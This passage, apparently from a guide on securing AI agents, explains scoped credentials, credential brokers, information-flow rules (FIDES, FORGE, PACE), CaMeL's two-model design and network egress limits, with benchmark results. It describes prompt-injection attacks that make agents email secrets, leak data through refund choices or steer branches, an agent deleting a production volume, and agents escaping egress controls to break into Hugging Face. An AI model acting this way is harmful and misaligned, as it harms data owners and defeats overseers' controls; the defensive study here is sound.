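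Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. The shop's harness could likewise give the agent a handle for the current customer's order, so the agent never names an order itself.

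### What the token permitted and what the task needed

A token's excess permissions are the actions it allows that the task doesn't need. A misbehaving agent that holds the token can take any of those actions.

In a simplified version of the PocketOS case, an account has two projects, each with a staging and a production environment. The API offers four actions in each environment: add a domain, remove a domain, restart a service and delete a volume. A token for the whole account permits 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations of project, environment and action. Managing one project's live domains requires only two of these, adding and removing a domain in production.

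| Scope of the token | Permitted | Excess | Production volumes it can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| One project | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| One project, production only | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One project, production only, domain actions only | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing the token by place removes twelve of the fourteen unneeded combinations but leaves the one that can destroy the company's data. Abdelwahab says which places Railway's project tokens can reach but doesn't mention limits on actions. If there are none, the agent could still have deleted the live volume even if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest token that works for live domains. Crane asks for tokens that customers can also restrict by operation, as in the last row. An agent with that token could still take a website offline by removing its domain, but the company could add the domain back.

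The agent wasn't working on domains, so it needed none of the permissions the token granted. It should not have been able to access the token.

### Keeping secrets and backups out of reach

One remedy is to make tokens expire. If the PocketOS token had lasted an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry gives little protection while a token is still valid, since the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds. Railway's remote MCP server issues short-lived tokens after the user signs in through a browser and selects the workspaces and projects that the agent may use. It leaves no token on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a project that the user selected, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

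A credential broker runs as a separate process and keeps the key out of the agent's environment. The agent sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the result with the key removed. Instructions injected through an email can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never has it. The shop's harness already works this way if it keeps the payment key in its own process and gives the agent no way to read that process's memory or files.

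The agent can still use the key through the broker. A broker that adds its key to every request is a confused deputy, with the excessive permissions that Karp describes. It therefore needs rules on which actions and arguments it allows, like those for tool calls, and its key should have limited permissions in case the rules contain a mistake.

Backups limit the damage when other safeguards fail, but only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete them, overwrite them or shorten their retention period. The simplest arrangement is a separate backup account that copies data out of the production system, with its credentials stored where the agent can't read them. The company can then lose at most the changes made since the last good copy. Railway's *Backups* offers daily, weekly and monthly schedules, so a daily copy in a separate account would have cut PocketOS's initial loss from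 three months to about a day.

A period for undoing deletions is useful but covers less than a backup, because it only protects against the deletion of a whole volume or database. An agent can also empty the tables and leave the database in place. Since October 2025, Replit has kept deleted databases for seven days (Replit, 2025). For unwanted changes inside a production database, customers can restore it to an earlier moment, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on their plan (Replit, *Data recovery*). If nobody notices the damage in that time, only an older copy will help.

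### Whether narrow credentials stay narrow

Developers object that narrow credentials slow their work, and that the exceptions they make to avoid delays gradually widen access again. Some evidence supports them. On Replit's user forum, in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a developer accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them "a little annoying" during active development and asks for the old arrangement. Another user suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would put live data back where the agent can delete it. Old arrangements can also persist. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database credential, so the original and the copy shared data. Replit shut down the last of these databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad's announcement.

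Hardy saw access rules deteriorate in a similar way at Tymshare. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. The last time he wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

The best answer is to make the narrow credential the easiest one to get. PocketOS ended up with an account-wide token because, as Abdelwahab admits, that was the easiest option. Replit's users get the development connection automatically and can test changes on a temporary copy of production, so giving the agent more access takes extra work. Expiry also counters drift towards broader access, because a broad token that someone issued in an emergency stops working by itself. Before renewing a credential, a company can compare the permissions it grants with those the agent has used.

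Hardy reports that capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that his firm's systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, and performed very well. He was describing his own company's product and gives no measurements. Some customers also want narrower credentials. After the PocketOS deletion, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its infrastructure, and another participant in the thread wanted scoped keys. None of this shows how many hours of a team's time narrow credentials take. But the known complaint at Replit is about annoyance, while PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday serving drivers whose bookings they couldn't see.

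Like rules on tool calls, these credentials take the shop little effort to maintain, because its agent's work hardly changes. The agent can keep the same ones for months: a key that can only issue refunds, an account that can only send email, and a read-only account for customer records. The read-only account stops the agent from deleting those records, but the agent can still copy them into an email.

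## Keeping personal data from leaving: rules on data flow

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The support agent has all three because it reads customer records, reads customers' messages and can send email. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw of this kind in a deployed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw became public in June 2025 and could have let an outsider extract data from a user's session without any action by the user.

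Removing any one of the capabilities prevents this kind of theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or write to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. The shop can't use the first two options, because its customers are strangers and the agent needs their records to answer them. It has to restrict what the agent sends.

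### Filters and flow rules

The shop's classifier for outgoing emails is a content filter, which judges the text itself. It may recognise a card number or a description of someone's purchases, but miss the same information once the agent has paraphrased, translated or encoded it, or split it across several emails. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a check that searches for known secrets in a fixed set of encodings, and states that the check does not cover paraphrase, translation or fragmentation.

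Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

A flow rule ignores the wording and considers what influenced the email. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give a short example, which their system FORGE enforces:

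refuse(*a*) if external(*a*) and tainted(*a*) and secret(*a*)

FORGE refuses an action if it sends something to an external recipient, was influenced by untrusted input, and depends on sensitive data. Encoding the data doesn't get an email past the rule, because the email still depends on that data. The rule also refuses harmless emails that meet all three conditions.

Filters remain useful when the decision to send a message depends on what it says. Palumbo and colleagues describe a case in OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, in which a manager asks when an employee is free. Any answer depends on private information, so a flow rule would have to allow all answers or refuse them all. They had a language model check the draft reply for reasons the employee was unavailable. The first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner, and the second gave only the times. They concede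 that a missed phrase would be a privacy breach and that nobody has established the check's error rate under attack.

### How labels spread

To apply a flow rule, the harness must know what influenced each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

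Combining data combines the labels. Text drawn from several sources is trusted only if every source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Anna and the staff may read one record, and Ben and the staff may read another, then only the staff may read a summary of both:

{Anna, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

The model's output is labelled in the same way. It takes the combined label of everything the model has read in the session, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped the output. A tool call takes that label too, and the tool's result combines the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

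Data must also keep its labels when it is stored, as it does in Tether. Otherwise the support agent could copy Anna's record into its notes file, then in a later session read the notes as public data and email them to anyone.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules that use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it, or *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of permitted readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this second rule the permitted-flow policy. On its own, it doesn't prevent prompt injection. Injected text can still make the agent send an email, but only to people who may read its contents.

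### How FORGE enforces its rule

FORGE wraps the functions that the agent's software uses to call models and tools, as well as two common libraries for web requests. A separate service records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow to each later event that it may have influenced. FORGE holds each action until the graph contains everything that led up to it, then checks the action against the rules before it runs. If the rules forbid the action, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

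The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. Two statements are enough to define untrusted influence. The first marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, and the second if it depends on a tainted event. Like Tether's labels, the definition covers dependency chains of any length.

This protection holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph contains every relevant influence. A missing arrow in the graph can let data out, while an extra one can only cause a needless refusal. The wrapping code, the graph service and the monitor with its policy engine must therefore be trusted, and the rules must be correct. FORGE doesn't monitor raw network connections that bypass the wrapped functions, so an agent that can run its own code also needs network-level blocking.

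Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-4.1-mini, an old model. They asked it to summarise an outside company's document, which contained injected instructions to email secret merger plans to that company. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE's rule in place, it tried six times across five trials to email an external address, and FORGE blocked every attempt. In a separate task, the agent emailed a summary of an internal report to a colleague, which FORGE allowed in all five trials. The mean time per task rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent kept working after a refusal. In another test, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

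The trials show only that the implementation worked in this set-up and that the model kept attempting the forbidden email.

### The support agent in five steps

Suppose someone writes to the shop in Anna's name and asks it to send her order details to a new email address. The harness labels the agent's session after each step and applies the readers rule to every email.

| Step | Integrity | Who may read | Decision on the email |
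|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness opens a case for Anna's order and gives the agent its instructions | Trusted | Anyone | None requested |
| 2. The agent looks up Anna's record | Trusted | Anna and staff | None requested |
| 3. The agent reads the message sent in Anna's name | Untrusted | Anna and staff | None requested |
| 4. The agent emails the order details to Anna's address on record | Untrusted | Anna and staff | Permitted |
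| 5. The agent tries to email them to the new address | Untrusted | Anna and staff | Refused |

FORGE's three-part rule would block both emails if the shop counted every customer as an external recipient. Anna is outside the company, an untrusted message influenced the reply, and her record is sensitive. The readers rule suits the shop better because it allows Anna to see her own data.

The readers rule also covers mistakes that involve no attacker. Suppose the agent picks the wrong address right after step 2, before it has read any untrusted text. The readers rule would block that email, but FORGE's rule would allow it because no untrusted text has influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a stricter policy based on security clearances, which blocks such an email whether or not untrusted text played a part. A shop that wants protection from an agent's own errors shouldn't block emails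 only when untrusted text has influenced them.

In this case, the earlier rule of sending email only to the address on record would produce the same two results. Labels are useful when the agent has good reason to write to several people, such as a customer, a courier and a supplier, who are each allowed to see different data.

Someone still has to assign the labels correctly. If Anna's record includes a delivery note that she typed, the note is untrusted even though the rest came from the shop. The harness can label the fields separately or treat the whole record as untrusted, which causes more refusals.

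### When everything becomes restricted

In a simple system, labels only become stricter as a session goes on. After step 3, everything the support agent does is untrusted. If the shop also enforced the rule on consequential actions, the agent could not do most of its job, which is issuing refunds after reading customers' messages.

Costa and colleagues measured this drawback with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

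| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no flow rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Standard agent with flow rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with flow rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules made the standard agent fail more than half its banking tasks and most of its Slack tasks. Travel tasks avoided these losses because the rules let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data left.

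FIDES recovers some of the loss by hiding text from the model. When a tool result would tighten the session's label, FIDES stores the result and shows the model only a variable name. The agent can pass that variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward a message. If it needs a fact from the hidden text, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and can restrict the answer to yes or no. It can also read the full text and accept the stricter label. CaMeL, a related design, doesn't offer that option. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the standard agent under the same rules, and with the stronger model o1, about 16 points more.

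Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against the standard agent. With rules, Costa and colleagues found no successful injections against any of the agents, after manually reviewing cases that the benchmark had scored as successes. This result is weaker than it looks because they marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from.

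Palumbo and colleagues used a different method to limit the loss of completed tasks, judging each argument of an action separately. Under their second policy, an agent that has read untrusted text may still act if the user asked for that kind of effect and the destination comes from the user's request or another trusted source. They compared this policy with FIDES's rules on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, and repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. Without flow rules, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. FIDES's rules cut successful attacks to 0.3% but also cut task completion to 33.2%. With the policy on arguments, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. The comparison probably understates FIDES's performance, because the researchers applied its rules to the benchmark's standard agent,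 apparently without hidden variables.

The remaining attacks needed no tool call. They made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which FORGE didn't check in this set-up.

PACE provides further evidence that the user's request is a better basis for decisions than labels alone. It runs two checks immediately before each tool call. One looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe action, and the other determines whether the user's request authorises the action's effects. Li and colleagues tested each check separately on a subset of AgentDojo with Qwen-3.8-27B. Each reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but the agent completed only 13.6% of tasks with the path check and 64.6% with the authority check, compared with 76.8% with no defence.

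Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack rate of any defence in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks on gpt-5.6-luna, the success rate fell from 100% to 8.11% with PACE. An adaptive search for new attacks succeeded on none of 30 targets, though the confidence interval extends to 11.4%. Li and colleagues also prove that a stricter version of PACE cuts every path its graph represents, given correct labels and working tools. In the version they tested, the authority check can restore a call that the path check blocked, so the proof doesn't cover those calls.

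### Who grants the exceptions

Some legitimate work requires sending data to people whom the label excludes. A courier needs Anna's delivery address, for example, but her record lists only Anna and the staff as readers. The shop can allow this through declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label. It could write a small function that takes an order number and returns only the delivery address, with the courier added to its readers. The agent may call the function but can't change labels itself, since it could otherwise bypass the flow rule.

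A person can also grant the exception. In Palumbo and colleagues' OpenClaw deployment, a client may receive data about an unreleased product only if the event graph contains a vice-president's approval, so the agent can't satisfy the condition by rewording its answer.

FIDES can make exceptions based on how much information an answer can hold. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because an answer of at most one bit is too small to contain an injected instruction, though it can still be false. If the questions are about confidential data, *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities, so twenty are enough to single out one customer among a million. Such an exception therefore needs a limit on the number of questions.

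Costa and colleagues also discuss allowing confidential data to leave only when no untrusted text has influenced the action. An outsider then can't trigger such a release, and they argue that one can assume the disclosure is intentional. That assumption is too strong for agents, which can choose the wrong recipient without any outside influence. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss model errors.

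Any exception to the rules can have gaps. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the policy on arguments let an attacker's hotel booking through in three runs because the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates and the policy didn't check the user's price limit. In Li and colleagues' tests on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded between 23.8% and 40.5% of the time against agents using FIDES, more often than against undefended agents. The quality of the rules may also explain this result. Good results on one set of tools may not carry over to another that needs different labels and rules.

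### Leaks through the choice of action

Suppose an attacker who has placed an order wants to know whether Ben bought a certain medicine. The attacker's message tells the agent to look up Ben's record and, if he bought the medicine, refund one euro on the attacker's order. The refund request contains only an order number and an amount. If the shop applies the readers rule only to emails, the rule doesn't cover the refund, and the attacker learns the answer by checking whether the money arrives.

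Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee restricts only data that passes directly into an output. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, and Li and colleagues note that a refusal can also reveal information.

The absence of such leaks is not a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor that judges each run separately can't enforce it exactly. Three possible agents show why:

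| Agent | If Ben bought the medicine | If Ben did not buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Always refunds | Refund | Refund |
| Never refunds | No refund | No refund |
| Follows the attacker's message | Refund | No refund |

Each cell in the last two columns is one run. The first two agents reveal nothing about Ben, because they do the same thing in both cases. The third agent reveals his purchase, but each of its runs matches a run of one of the harmless agents. A monitor that judges visible actions one run at a time would therefore have to block a harmless agent to stop the leak.

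The property that the shop wants is called noninterference: what an outsider can see must not depend on the secret. Language models behave partly at random, so Li and colleagues define it by comparing probabilities. For any two possible values *s* and *s*′ of the secret, with everything else the same,

*d*(*P*(visible outputs | *s*), *P*(visible outputs | *s*′)) ≤ *δ*

Here *d* measures the distance between the two probability distributions, and *δ* is the largest distance the shop will tolerate. Li and colleagues use this as a standard for comparison and don't claim that PACE meets it.

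A rule that blocks every externally visible action once the agent has read a secret would stop the leak, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive.

The shop can instead limit what each session reveals. If the attacker sees only whether a refund arrived, each session reveals at most one bit. Learning Ben's home address would take many sessions, but learning whether he bought the medicine would take only one. The earlier rule on record lookups therefore protects Ben better than any rule on sending, because an agent that can open only the record for the current order can't make a refund depend on Ben's record.

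## CaMeL: a design that keeps untrusted text away from the plan

To learn about Ben's medicine, the attacker needed the agent to open Ben's record, which nobody at the shop had asked it to do. A message could add that step because the agent read it before choosing its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents a system called CaMeL. In CaMeL, a model plans the whole task before any untrusted text arrives, so the text can't add a step.

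### The two-model pattern

The idea goes back to Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which splits an assistant into two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and has the tools. Untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, goes only to the reading model, which has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

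Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The planning model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The planning model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the reading model and stores the summary as $VAR2, which it shows to the user when the planning model requests it. The planning model directs the whole task without reading the email. It may receive an answer from the reading model only if software can check that answer, for example when it must be one of a few fixed categories.

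Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake passes untrusted text to the planning model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he writes that he learned of another flaw only from the CaMeL paper. Injected text can change the values that the steps use, even though it can't choose the steps. If a step needs Bob's address, the reading model may return an attacker's address instead.

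### One request, step by step

The paper's example is a user who asks, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" The user adds that Bob's address and the document he wants are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
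name     = read("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
address  = read("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

Each `read` line calls the reading model, which must return a value of the stated type. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record which sources a value came from and who may read it, much like the labels in FIDES. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, although Hardy used that word for a reference that carries a permission. In the example, the tags on `address` show that it came from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes may have influenced it.

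Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. If a policy refuses an email, the system can ask the user to approve it. Suppose the policy here is the readers rule, which requires every recipient to have permission to read the document. The table shows what an attacker could achieve by editing the notes.

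| Text added to the notes | Effect on the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to delete the user's files | None, as no line deletes anything | No files lost |
| A stranger's address in place of Bob's | `address` is false | The policy refuses the email |
| The address of a colleague who may read the document | `address` is false | The colleague receives the document |
| The name of another document that Bob may read | `name` is false | Bob receives the wrong document |

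The two-model pattern alone would stop only the deletion. The policy also protects against the stranger, but false values that satisfy the policy still get through.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If *π* is the program and *d* is the untrusted data, then

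calls(*π*, *d*) ∈ paths(*π*) for every *d*

where paths(*π*) is the set of routes through the program. If the program contains an "if", the data may decide which branch runs, but it can't create a branch. CaMeL is therefore a control for the property "untrusted text adds no steps". The reading model isn't one of the trusted parts, because the property holds whatever that model returns.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the program is right. If the planning model misunderstands the request and writes a line that deletes the notes, the interpreter deletes them unless a policy forbids it. Separating the models protects against prompt injection but not against the agent's own errors or overreach. The policies protect against all three, but only as far as someone has written suitable ones. The protection from separation also assumes that the request contains no hostile text. If a user pastes in text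 from a hostile web page, the planning model reads it.

The interpreter, the policies and the tags on tool results must all be trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the interpreter because only its Python code defines how tags spread, which makes the rules hard to audit. It also reports some unexpected behaviour in how tags spread. A formal definition of these rules would help meet the Anderson panel's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse.

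Having the whole plan in advance makes it possible to catch some bad plans before they run. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite-state machine, a map of its possible steps. A model checker then searches every path for rule violations, such as cutting a computer off from the network without approval. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the offending path and can repair the program before any tool has run.

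This check can also handle some rules that Schneider's monitors can't enforce, those that require something to happen eventually. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a security agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The shop could similarly reject any program that can end without either a refund or a handover to an employee. The check covers only the program, so it can't ensure that the payment service is working when the refund is due. It also simplifies loops, so it can reject safe programs.

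### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the source of many of the figures so far, has 97 ordinary tasks set in simulated office work, banking, Slack and travel. Testers pair each task with harmful goals from the same setting, such as sending money to an attacker, and plant instructions for those goals in tool results. They count how many tasks the agent completes and how many harmful goals it carries out.

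Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says its task performance is comparable to an undefended agent's. Later reruns support the security result but not the performance result. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the design the paper introduces. The test used an adapted version of the released code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to get reasonable results.

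CaMeL's policies account for much of the loss in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL, running GPT-5.2, completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies on and about twice as many with them off. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on the Slack tasks. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, but only about 15% more when neither did.

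Separating the models reduces task completion even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched all policies off and tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. Better planners probably lose less, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

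CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

AgentDojo's standard attacks have become too weak to show how much protection a design adds to a recent model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. Without policies, the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks. These models may still be vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for them.

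Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by giving any model that read an injected instruction that instruction as its task. This is a better test of a control than running a list of known attacks. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded against ELBA without policies, depending on the model, but with policies none of the 735 attacks on each model did. They didn't run this test on CaMeL, though they expect its separation of models to stop such attacks too.

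### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrating agent got information on job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. It didn't change the plan of the database agent or the orchestrator, but the orchestrator passed it on in the summary. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model processed the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

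The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they reach the next agent. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the remedy. On AssetOpsBench, the remedy reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points.

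### Agents that operate a screen

Planning ahead seems much harder for an agent that uses a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model write a program in advance that covers the likely situations. The program uses a vision model to describe the screen, checks the description for something expected, such as a cookie banner, and follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallback code that didn't run.

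The researchers, who include two of CaMeL's designers, report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five attempts per task on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that the undefended agent had solved, the protected agent solved 62 in five attempts but only 31 on the first. A user would get the higher rate only with a reliable way to identify the successful attempt, and failed attempts may already have changed something. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again after every step, used 29.6 times as many.

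Foerster and colleagues also demonstrate an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can lead the agent to click it and land on an attacker's website. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attack adds no new step to the plan. Cross-checks with the page's code and with a second vision model did not stop every such attack.

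Policies are also harder to apply here because a click at certain coordinates may log the user in or delete a file, whereas a call to `send_email` has a clear meaning. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) links every click, command or API call that can trigger a protected action to the place where that action takes effect. The shop's payment service already works this way, because its cap on refunds applies however the request reaches it.

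### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks can't be planned from the request alone, however good the planner is. An agent buying something may find that the shop requires a login, and then that the login requires a code sent by email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so AgentDojo favours designs that plan first. *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties. The table gives the paper's results with GPT-4o. DRIFT, the only defence in the table not yet described, makes an initial plan but lets a validator approve departures from it.

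| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security here has no practical value, because an agent that makes no progress is easy to protect. However, the benchmark contains only the kind of task CaMeL handles worst, and the testers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. A company's own work will usually include more predictable tasks.

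Foerster and colleagues reply that computer tasks are more predictable than they look, and that better planning models will cover more of them. Their results support this for routine obstacles such as cookie banners. They concede that the planner must cover many more situations when requests are vague, and a program can't cover an instruction whose content nobody knows yet.

ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, lets the agent replan as it works instead of fixing a plan in advance. The agent writes a short program, reads the result and writes another. Before each program runs, a type check rejects any forbidden kinds of action. Once a model has read untrusted data, labels restrict what it may do next. These policies still block legitimate work. In the worst-case test, ELBA completed 294 to 351 of 735 tasks with policies, depending on the model, and 494 to 558 without them.

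A third reply is to build agents that do less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They describe six patterns for narrower agents, all of which require that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, cannot trigger a consequential action.

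| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misjudged |
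| Two models | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variable names | Falsify a value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value or steer a branch |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action taken before the removal |

The planning objection applies directly to the shop's agent, because the customer's message determines the task. But customers mostly want a few things, so the shop can write one program to handle all messages, without a planning model. The reading model sorts each message into "refund", "delivery question" or "other". The refund branch takes the order from the shop's database and applies the usual limits, the delivery branch replies to the address on record, and everything else goes to an employee. An attacker can still choose the branch, as any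 customer can by asking for a refund. But no branch opens another customer's record, so the message about Ben's medicine would at most get the attacker an ordinary refund check on their own order.

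## Blocking network egress: OpenAI's research sandbox in 2026

The shop can rely on one fixed program because its agent never runs code of its own. Coding and research agents run code that can open network connections a monitor like FORGE doesn't cover. Their operators therefore also restrict egress (data or requests leaving the system) in the network itself.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got around restrictions on network egress and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August, describes the incident.

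### Allowlists and proxies

The simplest restriction is to block every outgoing connection. Most agents need something from outside, such as a software package, so operators usually allow only a short list of destinations. They can enforce the list with a firewall, which allows or drops connections according to their address, or with a proxy, a program that receives each outgoing request and forwards it only if the destination is on the list. Either one has to run outside the sandbox, because an agent that takes full control of the sandbox can change any setting inside it.

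Unlike a content filter, a network rule is unaffected by paraphrase or encoding. It refuses a forbidden destination whatever the agent sends there.

The rule is much weaker when a permitted site hosts material from many users, because listing the site usually permits every account on it, including accounts whose credentials the agent has found. In July, the agents used public datasets on Hugging Face and one customer's account at another company to store stolen material and pass it to each other.

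Permission to read from the internet can also let data out. In late May, OpenAI's agents wrote files to Hugging Face through a web cache, a service that supplied some workloads with internet content. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. A proxy can refuse uploads, but an agent still chooses the address when it requests a page and could put data in it.

### The sandbox before July

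OpenAI ran its training and evaluation work in containers, isolated environments for running code. Each run had its own container, often with a shell, a browser and Python. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Some workloads could use the web cache, and many had no internet access.

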